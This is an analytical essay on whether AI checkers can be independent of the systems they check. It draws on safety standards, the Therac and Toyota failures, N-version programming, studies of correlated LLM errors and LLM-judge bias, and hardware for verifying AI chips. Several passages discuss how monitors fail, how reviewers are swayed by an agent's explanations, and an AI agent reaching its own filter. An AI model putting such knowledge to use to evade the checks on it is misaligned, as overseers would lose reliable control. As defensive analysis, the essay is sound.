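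A software check failed at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program was supposed to test whether the turntable was in the right place, but it ran the test only when a one-byte counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, and a byte that holds 255 returns to zero when one is added, so the program skipped the test on every 256th pass. The operator gave a command during one of those passes, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads over two attempts instead of 86. The processor and memory had run the program correctly, so another computer with the same program would have had the same gap.

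AECL's remedies included software corrections and a new circuit that shut off the beam after a single high pulse, independently of the software. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming an accident on one cause, and the missing interlocks were only part of the cause here. A single programmer had written the software, with very little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification.

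The bank has no obvious equivalent of the Therac-20's fuses, because no circuit can detect an unfair refusal the way one can detect too much radiation.

### Toyota's throttle control

From 2002, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle valve with sensors, a motor and a computer. Some drivers later reported that their cars had accelerated on their own. The US road-safety regulator asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

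NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reports that complaints of unintended acceleration were rare, at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, and became more frequent after publicity. The engineers found several layers of protection, including a second processor that exchanged regular signals with the main one and a fuel cut that limited engine speed when the driver released the pedal. They identified two ways the electronics might still open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. One required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors, and the other required a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system did not detect. They examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path that would produce such a malfunction.

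NASA's engineers wrote that the lack of proof of an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur", and that no reasonable amount of testing could show that a system this complex had no errors. The US Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found "no evidence" of an electronic cause for large unintended accelerations. Toyota claimed more than NASA had concluded. In a statement printed by WardsAuto, it said its design ensured that "a real world, un-commanded acceleration of the vehicle cannot occur".

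In 2013, a jury in Oklahoma heard a lawsuit over a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had spent about 18 months with Toyota's code. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, reports that the main processor ran 24 tasks. One of them, which Barr called Task X, worked out how far to open the throttle and also contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described.

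The operating system kept one bit in memory for each task to record whether that task should run. If the bit for Task X flipped, the task stopped and the pedal no longer had any effect. Another task kept driving the throttle motor with the last command it had received. The fail-safes that should have intervened stopped along with Task X. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) quotes Barr calling this design "a house of cards". In one test, a car with cruise control set to 68 miles an hour went above 90 after Task X stopped, and no fail-safe acted during 30 seconds of unintended acceleration.

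This matches the critics' premise about shared ways of failing almost perfectly, but the main thing the throttle control and its fail-safes shared was a software task, Task X. Toyota could have put the fail-safes in another task on the same processor, where the loss of Task X alone would not have stopped them. They would still have depended on the operating system's list of running tasks, which a larger memory fault could damage.

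The car also had a physically separate monitor chip with its own software, but by Barr's account it did little to help because Toyota's supplier had given it the wrong checks. Three of them were useless once Task X had stopped because they had no information about what the driver wanted. A fourth compared brake signals and could return the throttle to idle in about a fifth of a second, but only after the driver pressed or released the pedal. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the check would not act until the driver took their foot off the brake completely, which few people would do in a runaway car. Barr suggested a simple extra rule that would reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The monitor chip already had the inputs and spare memory for this, so he estimated that it would add no cost per car.

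Barr and NASA disagree partly because they had different information. NASA listed error correction among the protections for the main processor's memory. Barr said the memory had none, and that Toyota had told NASA otherwise. NASA also believed the software stored copies of its important throttle variables, but Barr found that it kept no copy of the throttle command. Barr had also read the monitor chip's code, which NASA never received.

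Barr's evidence about the crash is weaker than his evidence about the design. The tests stopped Task X deliberately, so they show what happens when it stops but not how often it would stop by itself. Barr admitted he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and argued that restarting the car had erased the traces. Nobody produced a record of corrupted memory from the crashed Camry. The jury found against Toyota, but a civil jury only has to find an explanation more likely than not. It's reasonable to accept that the fail-safes were badly placed and to remain unsure whether this caused the crash.

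### Two programs on one computer

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main international standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It grades protective functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 3 function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, and a SIL 4 function must have fewer than one in a hundred million.

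Part 3 of the standard covers software. When programs with different levels run on one computer, the engineer must develop all of them to the strictest of those levels, or show that they are independent in *space* and *time*, or show that something controls any breach of that independence. Independence in space means that one program cannot change another's data. Independence in time means that one program cannot make another fail by using too much of the processor or by locking something that both need. If the bank's filter were a SIL 3 function, the bank would have to show that the loan model could not interfere with the filter, or develop the model to SIL 3 as well, which nobody knows how to do with a large neural network.

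The contents list of the standard's third part (IEC, 2010) includes an Annex F on "non-interference between software elements on a single computer". The annex is informative, meaning engineers don't have to follow it. Its methods, which are also used in ordinary operating systems and seL4, include memory protection by the processor, fixed schedules, and time limits that stop a program if it runs too long.

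The weak point is judging the evidence. Ladkin (2013), in *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, noted that the standard requires an analysis to establish non-interference, and asked how anyone establishes that the analysis was done well. For seL4 the answer is unusually clear, because a program can check every step of its proofs. Most industrial systems rely on reviews and tests. Larrucea Ortube, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Siegen, worked out safety arguments for a hypervisor and for commercial multicore processors that run critical and less critical functions together, giving certifiers something concrete to examine.

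Chemical plants and refineries have a related standard, IEC 61511. One system controls the process and another shuts it down in an emergency. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group in Britain, describes four ways to arrange the two systems. *Air-gapped* systems have separate controllers, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. *Interfaced* systems add a simple data link between the controllers. *Integrated* systems have closer connections, and *common* systems use one platform for both jobs. The group calls the air gap a "legacy concept". So plant engineers have been moving towards more sharing, even though they know the risk of fire.

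### Two channels on one chip

Annex F covers interference between programs, but a faulty chip could disrupt two programs even if neither interfered with the other. Annex E of IEC 61508 Part 2 addresses this by setting conditions for putting two redundant channels on a single chip. Each channel needs its own block of circuits and its own inputs and outputs. The designer then estimates β, the share of failures that hit both channels.

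The estimate starts at 33%. Features that tie the channels together, such as a watchdog on the same chip, raise it, and features that separate them, such as separate power supply pins, lower it. The final figure must not exceed 25%, and the design cannot be rated above SIL 3.

A limit of 25% is fairly loose. If each channel fails once in a thousand uses and a quarter of those failures are shared, the pair fails together about once in 4,000 uses, so the second channel makes the system only four times as reliable. The standard can allow this because it also limits how often the chip may fail. If a chip has 400 dangerous failures in a billion hours of use and a quarter of them affect both channels, the shared failures come to one in ten million hours, which is right at the boundary for SIL 3. A chip with twice as many failures would need a β below 12.5%.

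DGUV (2012), the German body for workplace accident insurance, says the main question about redundancy on one chip is whether designers have made common-cause failures unlikely enough. It adds that safety engineers, who are usually conservative, rule out such redundancy where the risk is particularly high. This is the closest IEC 61508 gets to supporting the critics' conclusion, and it applies only at the highest risk levels.

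Annex E may not fit the bank's filter well. According to eeNews Europe's *functional safety for integrated circuits*, it covers identical channels and seems aimed at processors that run two cores in step and compare their results. The filter and the loan model do different jobs, so comparing their outputs would reveal much less.

The next edition of the standard may be stricter. Computer&Automation reported that the planned third edition explicitly warned against relying on a chip's own diagnostics to find faults in that chip if its maker had not followed IEC 61508 during development. That condition describes nearly every server processor and GPU. The article promotes an Analog Devices chip with suitable diagnostics, so it has a reason to emphasize the warning, but the concern is fair. ByteDance's software found faults that the GPU maker's tests had missed, but nobody had certified the GPU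 or estimated how many faults the software and the tests would both miss.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, defines two conditions that arguments about AI checkers often fail to distinguish. *Freedom from interference* means that no failure in one part can spread to another and break a safety requirement. *Independence* is stronger because it also rules out common-cause failures.

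At the bank, a bug in the serving program that overwrote the filter's rules would be interference. A faulty memory chip that corrupted both programs' data would not be, because neither program corrupted the other, but it would show that the two were not independent. Software can provide a good deal of freedom from interference, but it can't do much about a faulty memory chip.

The standard requires the weaker condition when a critical function shares a computer with a less critical one, such as the brakes and a display. It requires the stronger one when a carmaker wants to split a demanding requirement between two parts. Car functions have levels from A to D, with D the strictest, and two level B parts may together satisfy a level D requirement if they are independent. A carmaker that splits a requirement this way must therefore look for anything that could disable both parts.

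Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* lists ways one program can disturb another. The first program may corrupt shared data, leave both programs waiting for each other forever, or "babble", sending messages faster than the other program can handle. According to the article, no single form of isolation is sufficient. Memory protection, for instance, would not stop babbling.

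German carmakers use a throttle-control scheme called E-Gas, which combines shared and separate hardware. The first level of software runs the engine. The second level, on the same processor, checks whether the engine is producing more power than the driver asked for. At the third level, a small separate device sends the processor test questions and cuts the power if the answers are wrong or late. This device only has to establish that the processor is still fit to run the second-level check, so it doesn't need to be able to run an engine. Barr cited this third level when he proposed his extra rule for Toyota's monitor chip.

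### Aircraft

Aircraft once had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or the displays. Putting several functions on one computer saves weight and power, but a fault in one function might then bring down another. Rushby, whose separation kernel makes one machine behave like several, examined this risk in a 1999 report on aircraft computers.

He proposed that a shared computer should be as good at containing faults as an ideal system in which every function has its own processor and devices, with dedicated lines between them. This resembles his 1981 proposal but adds faults and timing. Timing matters because a correct command to an aircraft's rudder is useless if it arrives too late.

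The criterion compares a shared computer with separate ones, which implies that separate computers are the better-understood design. It allows sharing if engineers can show that nothing was lost. Aviation software rules also require whatever keeps the functions apart to meet the strictest level of any function it protects. If this rule applied to the bank, Ubuntu would have to be at least as trustworthy as the filter.

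Programs on different cores of a multicore processor run at the same time and compete for the same cache and memory, so one program can disturb another. AMC 20-193, the European aviation regulator's 2022 guidance on this problem, calls any feature of the chip that allows such a disturbance an *interference channel*. The American regulator published equivalent guidance in 2024. A company seeking approval must identify these channels, prevent or limit their effects, and show that each program still finishes on time in the worst case.

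A hypothetical example shows why this takes work. A filter might need 2 milliseconds when it has the processor to itself, but 5 when another program keeps pushing its data out of the shared cache. If it has to answer within 4 milliseconds, it will pass every test on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one. A late answer is acceptable for the bank's filter if it fails closed, since the customer only waits a little longer, but not for a filter on a rudder command.

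The guidance, which applies to software in the top three of aviation's five levels, also covers failure of the processor itself. It allows the company to rely on a "safety net" outside the processor. Under a broader rule for large aircraft, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If the failure of one processor could cause a crash, the designer therefore needs something else that can keep the aircraft flying, however well the programs on that processor are kept apart.

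### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has a control system that keeps the reactor running and a protection system that shuts it down. Criterion 24 of the general design criteria in US regulations requires the two systems to be separate, though they may share some components. If a shared component fails, the rest of the protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

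Suppose four sensors measure the pressure in a reactor, and the protection system acts when two of them show a dangerous reading. The control system may also use one of the four. If that sensor sticks at a normal value, the control system might let the pressure rise, and the protection system would lose one of its sensors. Under the rule, designers must assume that the shared sensor will fail, and the other three must be enough to trigger the protection system even if one of them is also out of order.

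Criterion 22, on the independence of redundant channels, requires designers to use diversity, such as different measurements or different kinds of component, as far as is practical. This became difficult when plants replaced relays with computers. Four computers in four rooms have separate processors and power supplies, but if they all run the same program, one bug can disable all of them at once.

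The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy on common-cause failures in digital systems in 1993 and revised it in 2023. Applicants must examine whether such a failure could disable a safety function. The usual remedy had been a second, different way of performing that function. Under the revised policy, the commission also accepts other measures if applicants can justify them, and it lets applicants use risk estimates to decide how much protection they need. It still expects the control room to have displays and manual controls that the same failure would not disable.

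### How the rules compare

In the table, the protective function represents the checker, and the function it guards against represents the system being checked. The comparison is approximate because some of these rules were written for redundant channels rather than checkers.

| Rules | May they share a computer? | What evidence is necessary? | At what level of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, software | Yes | No interference in memory or time, or control of any breach; otherwise all the software meets the strictest level | Any, though hardware rules may still require a second computer |
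| IEC 61508, one chip | Yes, for two redundant channels | Separate circuits, and β of 25% or less | Up to SIL 3 of 4 |
| ISO 26262, cars | Yes | Freedom from interference; also no common-cause failures if the two parts share a requirement | Levels A to D, with stronger evidence at the top |
| Aircraft rules | Yes | Protected partitions, and limits on interference through cache and memory | Any, but no single failure may cause a catastrophe |
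| US nuclear criteria | Only in part | The protection system still meets its requirements after the shared part fails | Reactor protection |

The critics' argument needs the premise that sharing hardware is enough to rule out independence, and none of these rules contains it. Critics can fairly point to the last column, though, because engineers do ask for separate hardware where one fault could kill many people. They reached that position by considering what a particular fault would do and how often it would happen. A bank's wrong refusal can seriously harm an applicant, but the bank can usually reverse it, and few engineers would class it with a reactor accident.

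### What changes when the checked part is a learned model?

All these standards were developed for software that people write to a specification. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody can check it line by line against a design. ISO and IEC's 2024 technical report on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives advice but sets no requirements.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but other methods can compensate. Nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for Class III.

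It also sorts systems by the AI's role. At *usage level* A, the AI is part of the safety function. At level B, engineers use AI to develop that function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI cannot affect the safety function because it is sufficiently separated from it and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled.

If the bank's filter counted as a safety function, the loan model would be at level D on a computer that reliably kept the two apart and at level C on one that didn't. A model that got worse could also affect the filter indirectly by giving it more errors to catch. If new training doubled the model's errors from 200 to 400 in 10,000 applications, a filter that missed one error in 20 would let through 20 wrong scores instead of 10, even if the filter and the hardware stayed the same. A neural network monitor would be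 at level A, and the bank would have to justify both the monitor and its separation from the model.

The rules about isolation carry over to AI better than one might expect, because memory protection works the same way whether the other program is a spreadsheet or a neural network. A carmaker can run an uncertified model next to a certified check, as long as the computer keeps them apart and the check meets the required safety level. Writing the check is harder, because some limits, such as one on unfairness to self-employed applicants, are much more difficult to state and measure than a robot's speed limit.

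Newer documents mostly deal with this harder part. ISO 21448, a standard for cars, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on that standard and ISO 26262 to cover AI in road vehicles. In November 2025 the European aviation regulator put forward proposals on trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. ISO and IEC have also been preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to their report that is meant to turn its advice into requirements. Any of these documents would give a bank more guidance on how to test its model than on where to run its filter.

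The isolation rules are hard to meet on GPUs. AMC 20-193 requires a company to know how programs running on the same chip can slow each other down, and GPU makers publish little about this. Without that information, an engineer can measure how much one program slows another but can't be sure the measurements include the worst case.

Safety analysis also normally assumes that faults are accidental. Under IEC 61508, engineers should consider foreseeable deliberate attacks, but the standard's failure rates and its 25% limit on β apply to chips that wear out or malfunction by chance. A certificate based on those figures would give the bank little evidence about whether its filter was safe from an AI agent that tried to reach it.

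## Does a separate machine make a checker independent?

A bank that cannot show that its filter is safe from an AI agent might move the filter to a second server. This would make the filter harder for the agent to reach, and a faulty memory chip in one server would no longer affect both programs. But two programs can make the same mistake even when they share no hardware. In the 1980s, when some engineers hoped to make software reliable by writing several versions of the same program, computer scientists measured how often this happens.

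### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers call this method *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the versions on each input and accepts the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where parts wear out independently and a spare adds a lot of reliability. The NASA-led study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not automatically hold for software. Programs fail because of mistakes in their design, so the method works only if different teams make different mistakes.

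*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program received up to 100 radar echoes, tested 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book but not each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

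Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if even one result differed. Even by this strict standard, six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

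P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The chance that two or more programs fail together is 1 minus P₀ and minus the chance that exactly one fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 inputs in the million, but the actual number was 1,255. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, which rules out coincidence. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

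Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from California, failed on all 323 of those and on 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

Many of the shared failures came from errors of reasoning, which running each program on a separate computer would not have corrected. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees at one of the points but forgot that it could also be 180. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the student with the most experience in this type of programming shared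 several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

### Did the experiment use the method properly?

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They said the problem was too small, the programmers were students on a course, and the programs were tested too little. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams each used a different programming language, and only two pairs of faults were identical.

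Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they concede that UCLA may have chosen harder test cases. The six-language study had counted identical faults, but the relevant measure is how often programs fail on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. That study's specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

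The best evidence for their finding is that a team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which collected 20 programs from four universities, also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on that team.

Another objection, from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, was that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the majority make the *same* error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too. That is true of a system that must keep working, but Joseph's objection is stronger when applied to checkers. A bank can hold back a score when two programs disagree, so it can still detect a problem when both are wrong in different ways. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs this way to control signals, and turned the lights red whenever their results differed.

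Knight and Leveson concluded that a system built from different versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. They did not claim that using different versions is useless, but they left open how much it helps.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Writing in another language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle,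 they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times; the other 47 averaged about 173. But no group of three failed more than 419 times, so voting protected well against picking the worst program by bad luck.

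A bank that adds a second checker should therefore run both checkers on old applications where it knows the right answer, and measure how often both miss the same errors. This does not work for systems that must almost never fail, because nobody can run enough tests to see the rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence for such systems.

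### When one AI model checks another

The bank could use a second language model instead of a rule engine to check the first model's scores. The two models might seem independent if a different company trained each one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with three sets of data. Two of them held answers to multiple-choice questions, from 349 models on 12,032 questions and from 71 models on 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer:

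| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, on average | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models guessed at random among the wrong answers | 13% | 33% |

In the larger set, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same underlying architecture agreed about 8 points more often. Choosing a second model from a different company therefore helps only a little. Accurate models also shared more wrong answers than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

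Their third set is more like lending. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated 450 of the combinations by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, because when a person misjudges a CV, every model that judged it correctly seems to have made the same error.

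Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what happens when one such model marks another's work. They first needed a measure of similarity that would not rise merely because two good models are both usually right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1%, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they in fact agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. (The full measure also uses how confident each model is in every option.)

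Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Models that were more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that is legitimate, since a capable judge resembles other capable models, which deserve higher marks. But after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for every judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

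They also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Their results are correlations and come mostly from multiple-choice questions. The models in both studies are now old, but Ron and colleagues tested coding agents that ran on much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and these agents still repeated each other's mistakes. However, the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests never failed a later test.

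### Two continents or one server

Suppose the bank, in Frankfurt, sends each score to another company's language model in Singapore for checking. The two models share no chips, electricity or staff, but they learned from much of the same public text, so both might mistake the year-to-date total on an unusual payslip for one month's pay.

A rule engine on the bank's own server has not learned from any text. It can compare the income in the model's written reason with the income on the application form, and hold the score if they differ. A hardware fault could still make both the engine and the model fail, but going by ByteDance's figures, an average server of this size would have about one silent fault in 28 years, whereas payslips that the model could misread arrive every day.

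But the rule engine catches only problems that somebody thought to write a rule for. If the model underrates applicants from one district, there may be no rule against it, and the engine will then approve the score. A second language model might catch the problem, so the bank could reasonably use both.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI with simpler guards that engineers can understand completely. They accept that some guards need AI themselves. For example, a guard in a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles. They would protect those guards with still simpler ones.

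Charles Yeomans, chief executive of Atombeam, goes further in RTInsights' *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn’t. Should It?* (2026), arguing that the checker must never be another language model because agreement between two of them measures "shared statistics rather than truth". The numbers from Kim and colleagues do not support such a strict rule. When two models in their smaller set were both wrong, they gave different answers about 40% of the time, so comparing the answers would have exposed the error. Yeomans also wants the supervisor to run on the device where the work happens, since a remote data centre adds delay and one more thing that can fail.

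Another way to make checkers differ is to give them different information. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers for an AI agent such as a care robot. One checks the plan against instructions and rules, the next checks the surroundings before the robot acts, and the last monitors its movements. If the three guarantees fail 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, all of them hold at least 94% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. This is a position paper, and the design is untested.

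### What can a second machine still share?

The bank's second server could have its own processor, memory and power supply and still depend on many of the same things as the first.

| Still shared | How it could mislead both | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The bank wrote down a lending rule wrongly, and both programs follow it | Two teams write the requirements separately and compare them | Double the drafting, and time to settle differences |
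| Training data | Both models learned from past decisions that were unfair to one district | Written rules, or a model trained on other data | Rules cover fewer cases, and other data may be scarce |
| Inputs from the checked side | The first server passes on an altered application | The checker gets the form from the applicant, or the income from an employer | New connections, consent from applicants, slower decisions |
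| Update channel | One bad update breaks both | Separate update systems, with a delay between them | One server waits longer for security fixes |
| Chip maker | Both chips have the same design flaw | Chips from another manufacturer | A second set of software and spare parts |
| Owner | A manager has both programs changed | An outside organisation runs the checker | Fees, and an outsider's access to customers' data |

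Separate specifications are harder to get than they sound. Knight and Leveson describe one project that wrote two in a formal language and compared them mathematically before programming began. Another project had three specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote them all, so that person's misunderstandings of the problem could appear in all three. It is also unclear how much a second specification would help. According to Shape of Code, people often blame the shared specification for shared mistakes, but there is no known published study that tests this.

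Separate machines can still fail together if they share an update channel. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, each with its own processor and memory.

A different owner matters for the same reasons that engineers ask for managerial and financial independence. Some proposed devices would also capture their own evidence instead of accepting what the checked machine sends. Without a safeguard like this, a checker can work correctly and still approve a false account from that machine.

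### Reviewers who read the agent's explanation

A human reviewer shares no hardware with an AI system but can still lose independence. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The team, from the University of Oxford, the nonprofit SaferAI and elsewhere, studied AI agents that write code inside the companies that develop them. One of their methods traces how ordinary variation in each part of an organisation affects the other parts, even when nothing breaks.

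An agent hands over its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, and so tends to confirm that the code matches the agent's stated intention instead of working out independently whether the change is safe. Carlucci and colleagues say that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time will still start from the agent's description.

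The other safeguards have similar weaknesses. The agent also writes tests that help judge its later work, so the tests can share its blind spots. Automatic monitoring uses separate software, but Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that at OpenAI the results arrive about 30 minutes later, when a colleague may already have accepted the code. The same policies set the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. If the company relaxes those policies to get more work done, all its safeguards weaken together.

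Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe any code reviews, so they can describe how this would happen but not how often it does. The bank has the same arrangement, though, because its model sends each loan officer a score with a written reason. The officer could read the application and record an opinion before seeing the score or the reason. That would take several minutes per application, and at 10,000 applications a day the bank could do this only for a sample.

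### Changing the hardware, the design or both

The bank can vary the checker's hardware and design separately. In the table, "same design" means the checker runs the loan model again and compares the scores, and "different design" means the checker is a rule engine. A checker on a second server gets its own copy of the application.

| | Same design | Different design |
|---|---|---|
| **Same hardware** | Catches a bit that flips during one run, and most defects that come and go | Catches any score or reason that breaks a written rule, whether the cause is bad training, a software bug or a faulty GPU |
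| **Different hardware** | Also catches defects that appear on every run, and changes to the application or the model on the first server | Also catches broken rules when a fault or an intruder on the first server would have disabled the rule engine there, and changes to the application if it compares the two copies |

Changing both the checker's software and its server still misses some errors that other combinations catch. If a faulty GPU turns a good score into a believable bad one, a rule engine on either server will approve it because it breaks no rule. A copy of the model on the second server would expose the error, but it would also repeat every unfair refusal the model learned from its training data. A bank that can afford only one of them should start with the rules, because the model's own mistakes are probably far more common than hardware faults. It can add the copy later and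 use it to rerun only a sample of applications.

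## How would separate verification hardware for AI work, and what would it miss?

Rerunning a sample of the bank's applications on a second server is a small version of a scheme that researchers have designed for governments. It is meant for rival states that agree to limit how they develop or use AI but don't trust each other's chips. The researchers' designs add hardware that only checks what AI chips are doing. Some would put it in the same casing as the chip, others on the data centre's cables. Each design has an *operator*, who owns the AI chips, and an *inspector*, who wants evidence of how the operator uses them. At the bank, the inspector would be the regulator.

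### A processor beside the AI chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes the design closest to the chip, which would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, much smaller processor. All data going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the small processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. The small processor might also count the operations in a training run and stop the run at an agreed limit. If somebody broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the secret keys and permanently disabled the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it.

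The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules are software. A new rule would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, say three out of five, so neither the operator nor the inspector could change the rules alone. If the small processor went three months without an update, it could also block the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return to a minimal set of rules that all parties have permanently approved, so that a majority couldn't use updates to impose harsher and harsher rules.

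The small processor checks a rule by comparing the operator's claims with its own measurements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, lists five sources of data: the chip's memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic, its internal performance counters and its power use. An operator who wanted to lie would have to falsify all five consistently. Petrie and Aarne would also like the small processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, the type in the bank's server.

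Both sides have to trust the small processor and the enclosure, but they can treat the AI chip as a black box. This helps because a small open-source processor comes much closer than a GPU to meeting Anderson's condition that people can analyse and test all of it. The two sides could scan a random selection of finished processors and compare them with the published design. They could also fit three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, although one compromised processor might be able to sabotage the AI chip.

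The enclosure is harder to trust because it sits in the operator's building. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through a wall that is supposed to keep tools out. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today.

The 2024 report described work on a prototype made from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype was meant as a starting point and would not meet all the security requirements. The authors were confident that some version of the idea would work but unsure how secure it could be. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chips. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The authors wanted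 large-scale deployment by 2027, so they also looked for parts that an operator could add to existing machines.

### A network card as inspector

The network card is a promising candidate for separate verification hardware because it has its own processor and everything a server sends to other machines has to pass through it. It also works outside the server's operating system, so an agent that took over Ubuntu would not automatically control the card. Amazon's Nitro system, which Petrie and Aarne cite as a precedent, already relies on this separation, using network cards as the security boundary between customers' virtual machines.

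A card like this could compare the server's traffic with what the operator had declared, such as a list of machines meant to work together. At the bank, it could run the filter itself and drop any score the filter rejected. The bank's server already has two BlueField cards with their own processors, so this might need no new hardware. The regulator would have to trust the card's manufacturer, who signs its firmware, and make sure the bank had not connected the server to the network some other way.

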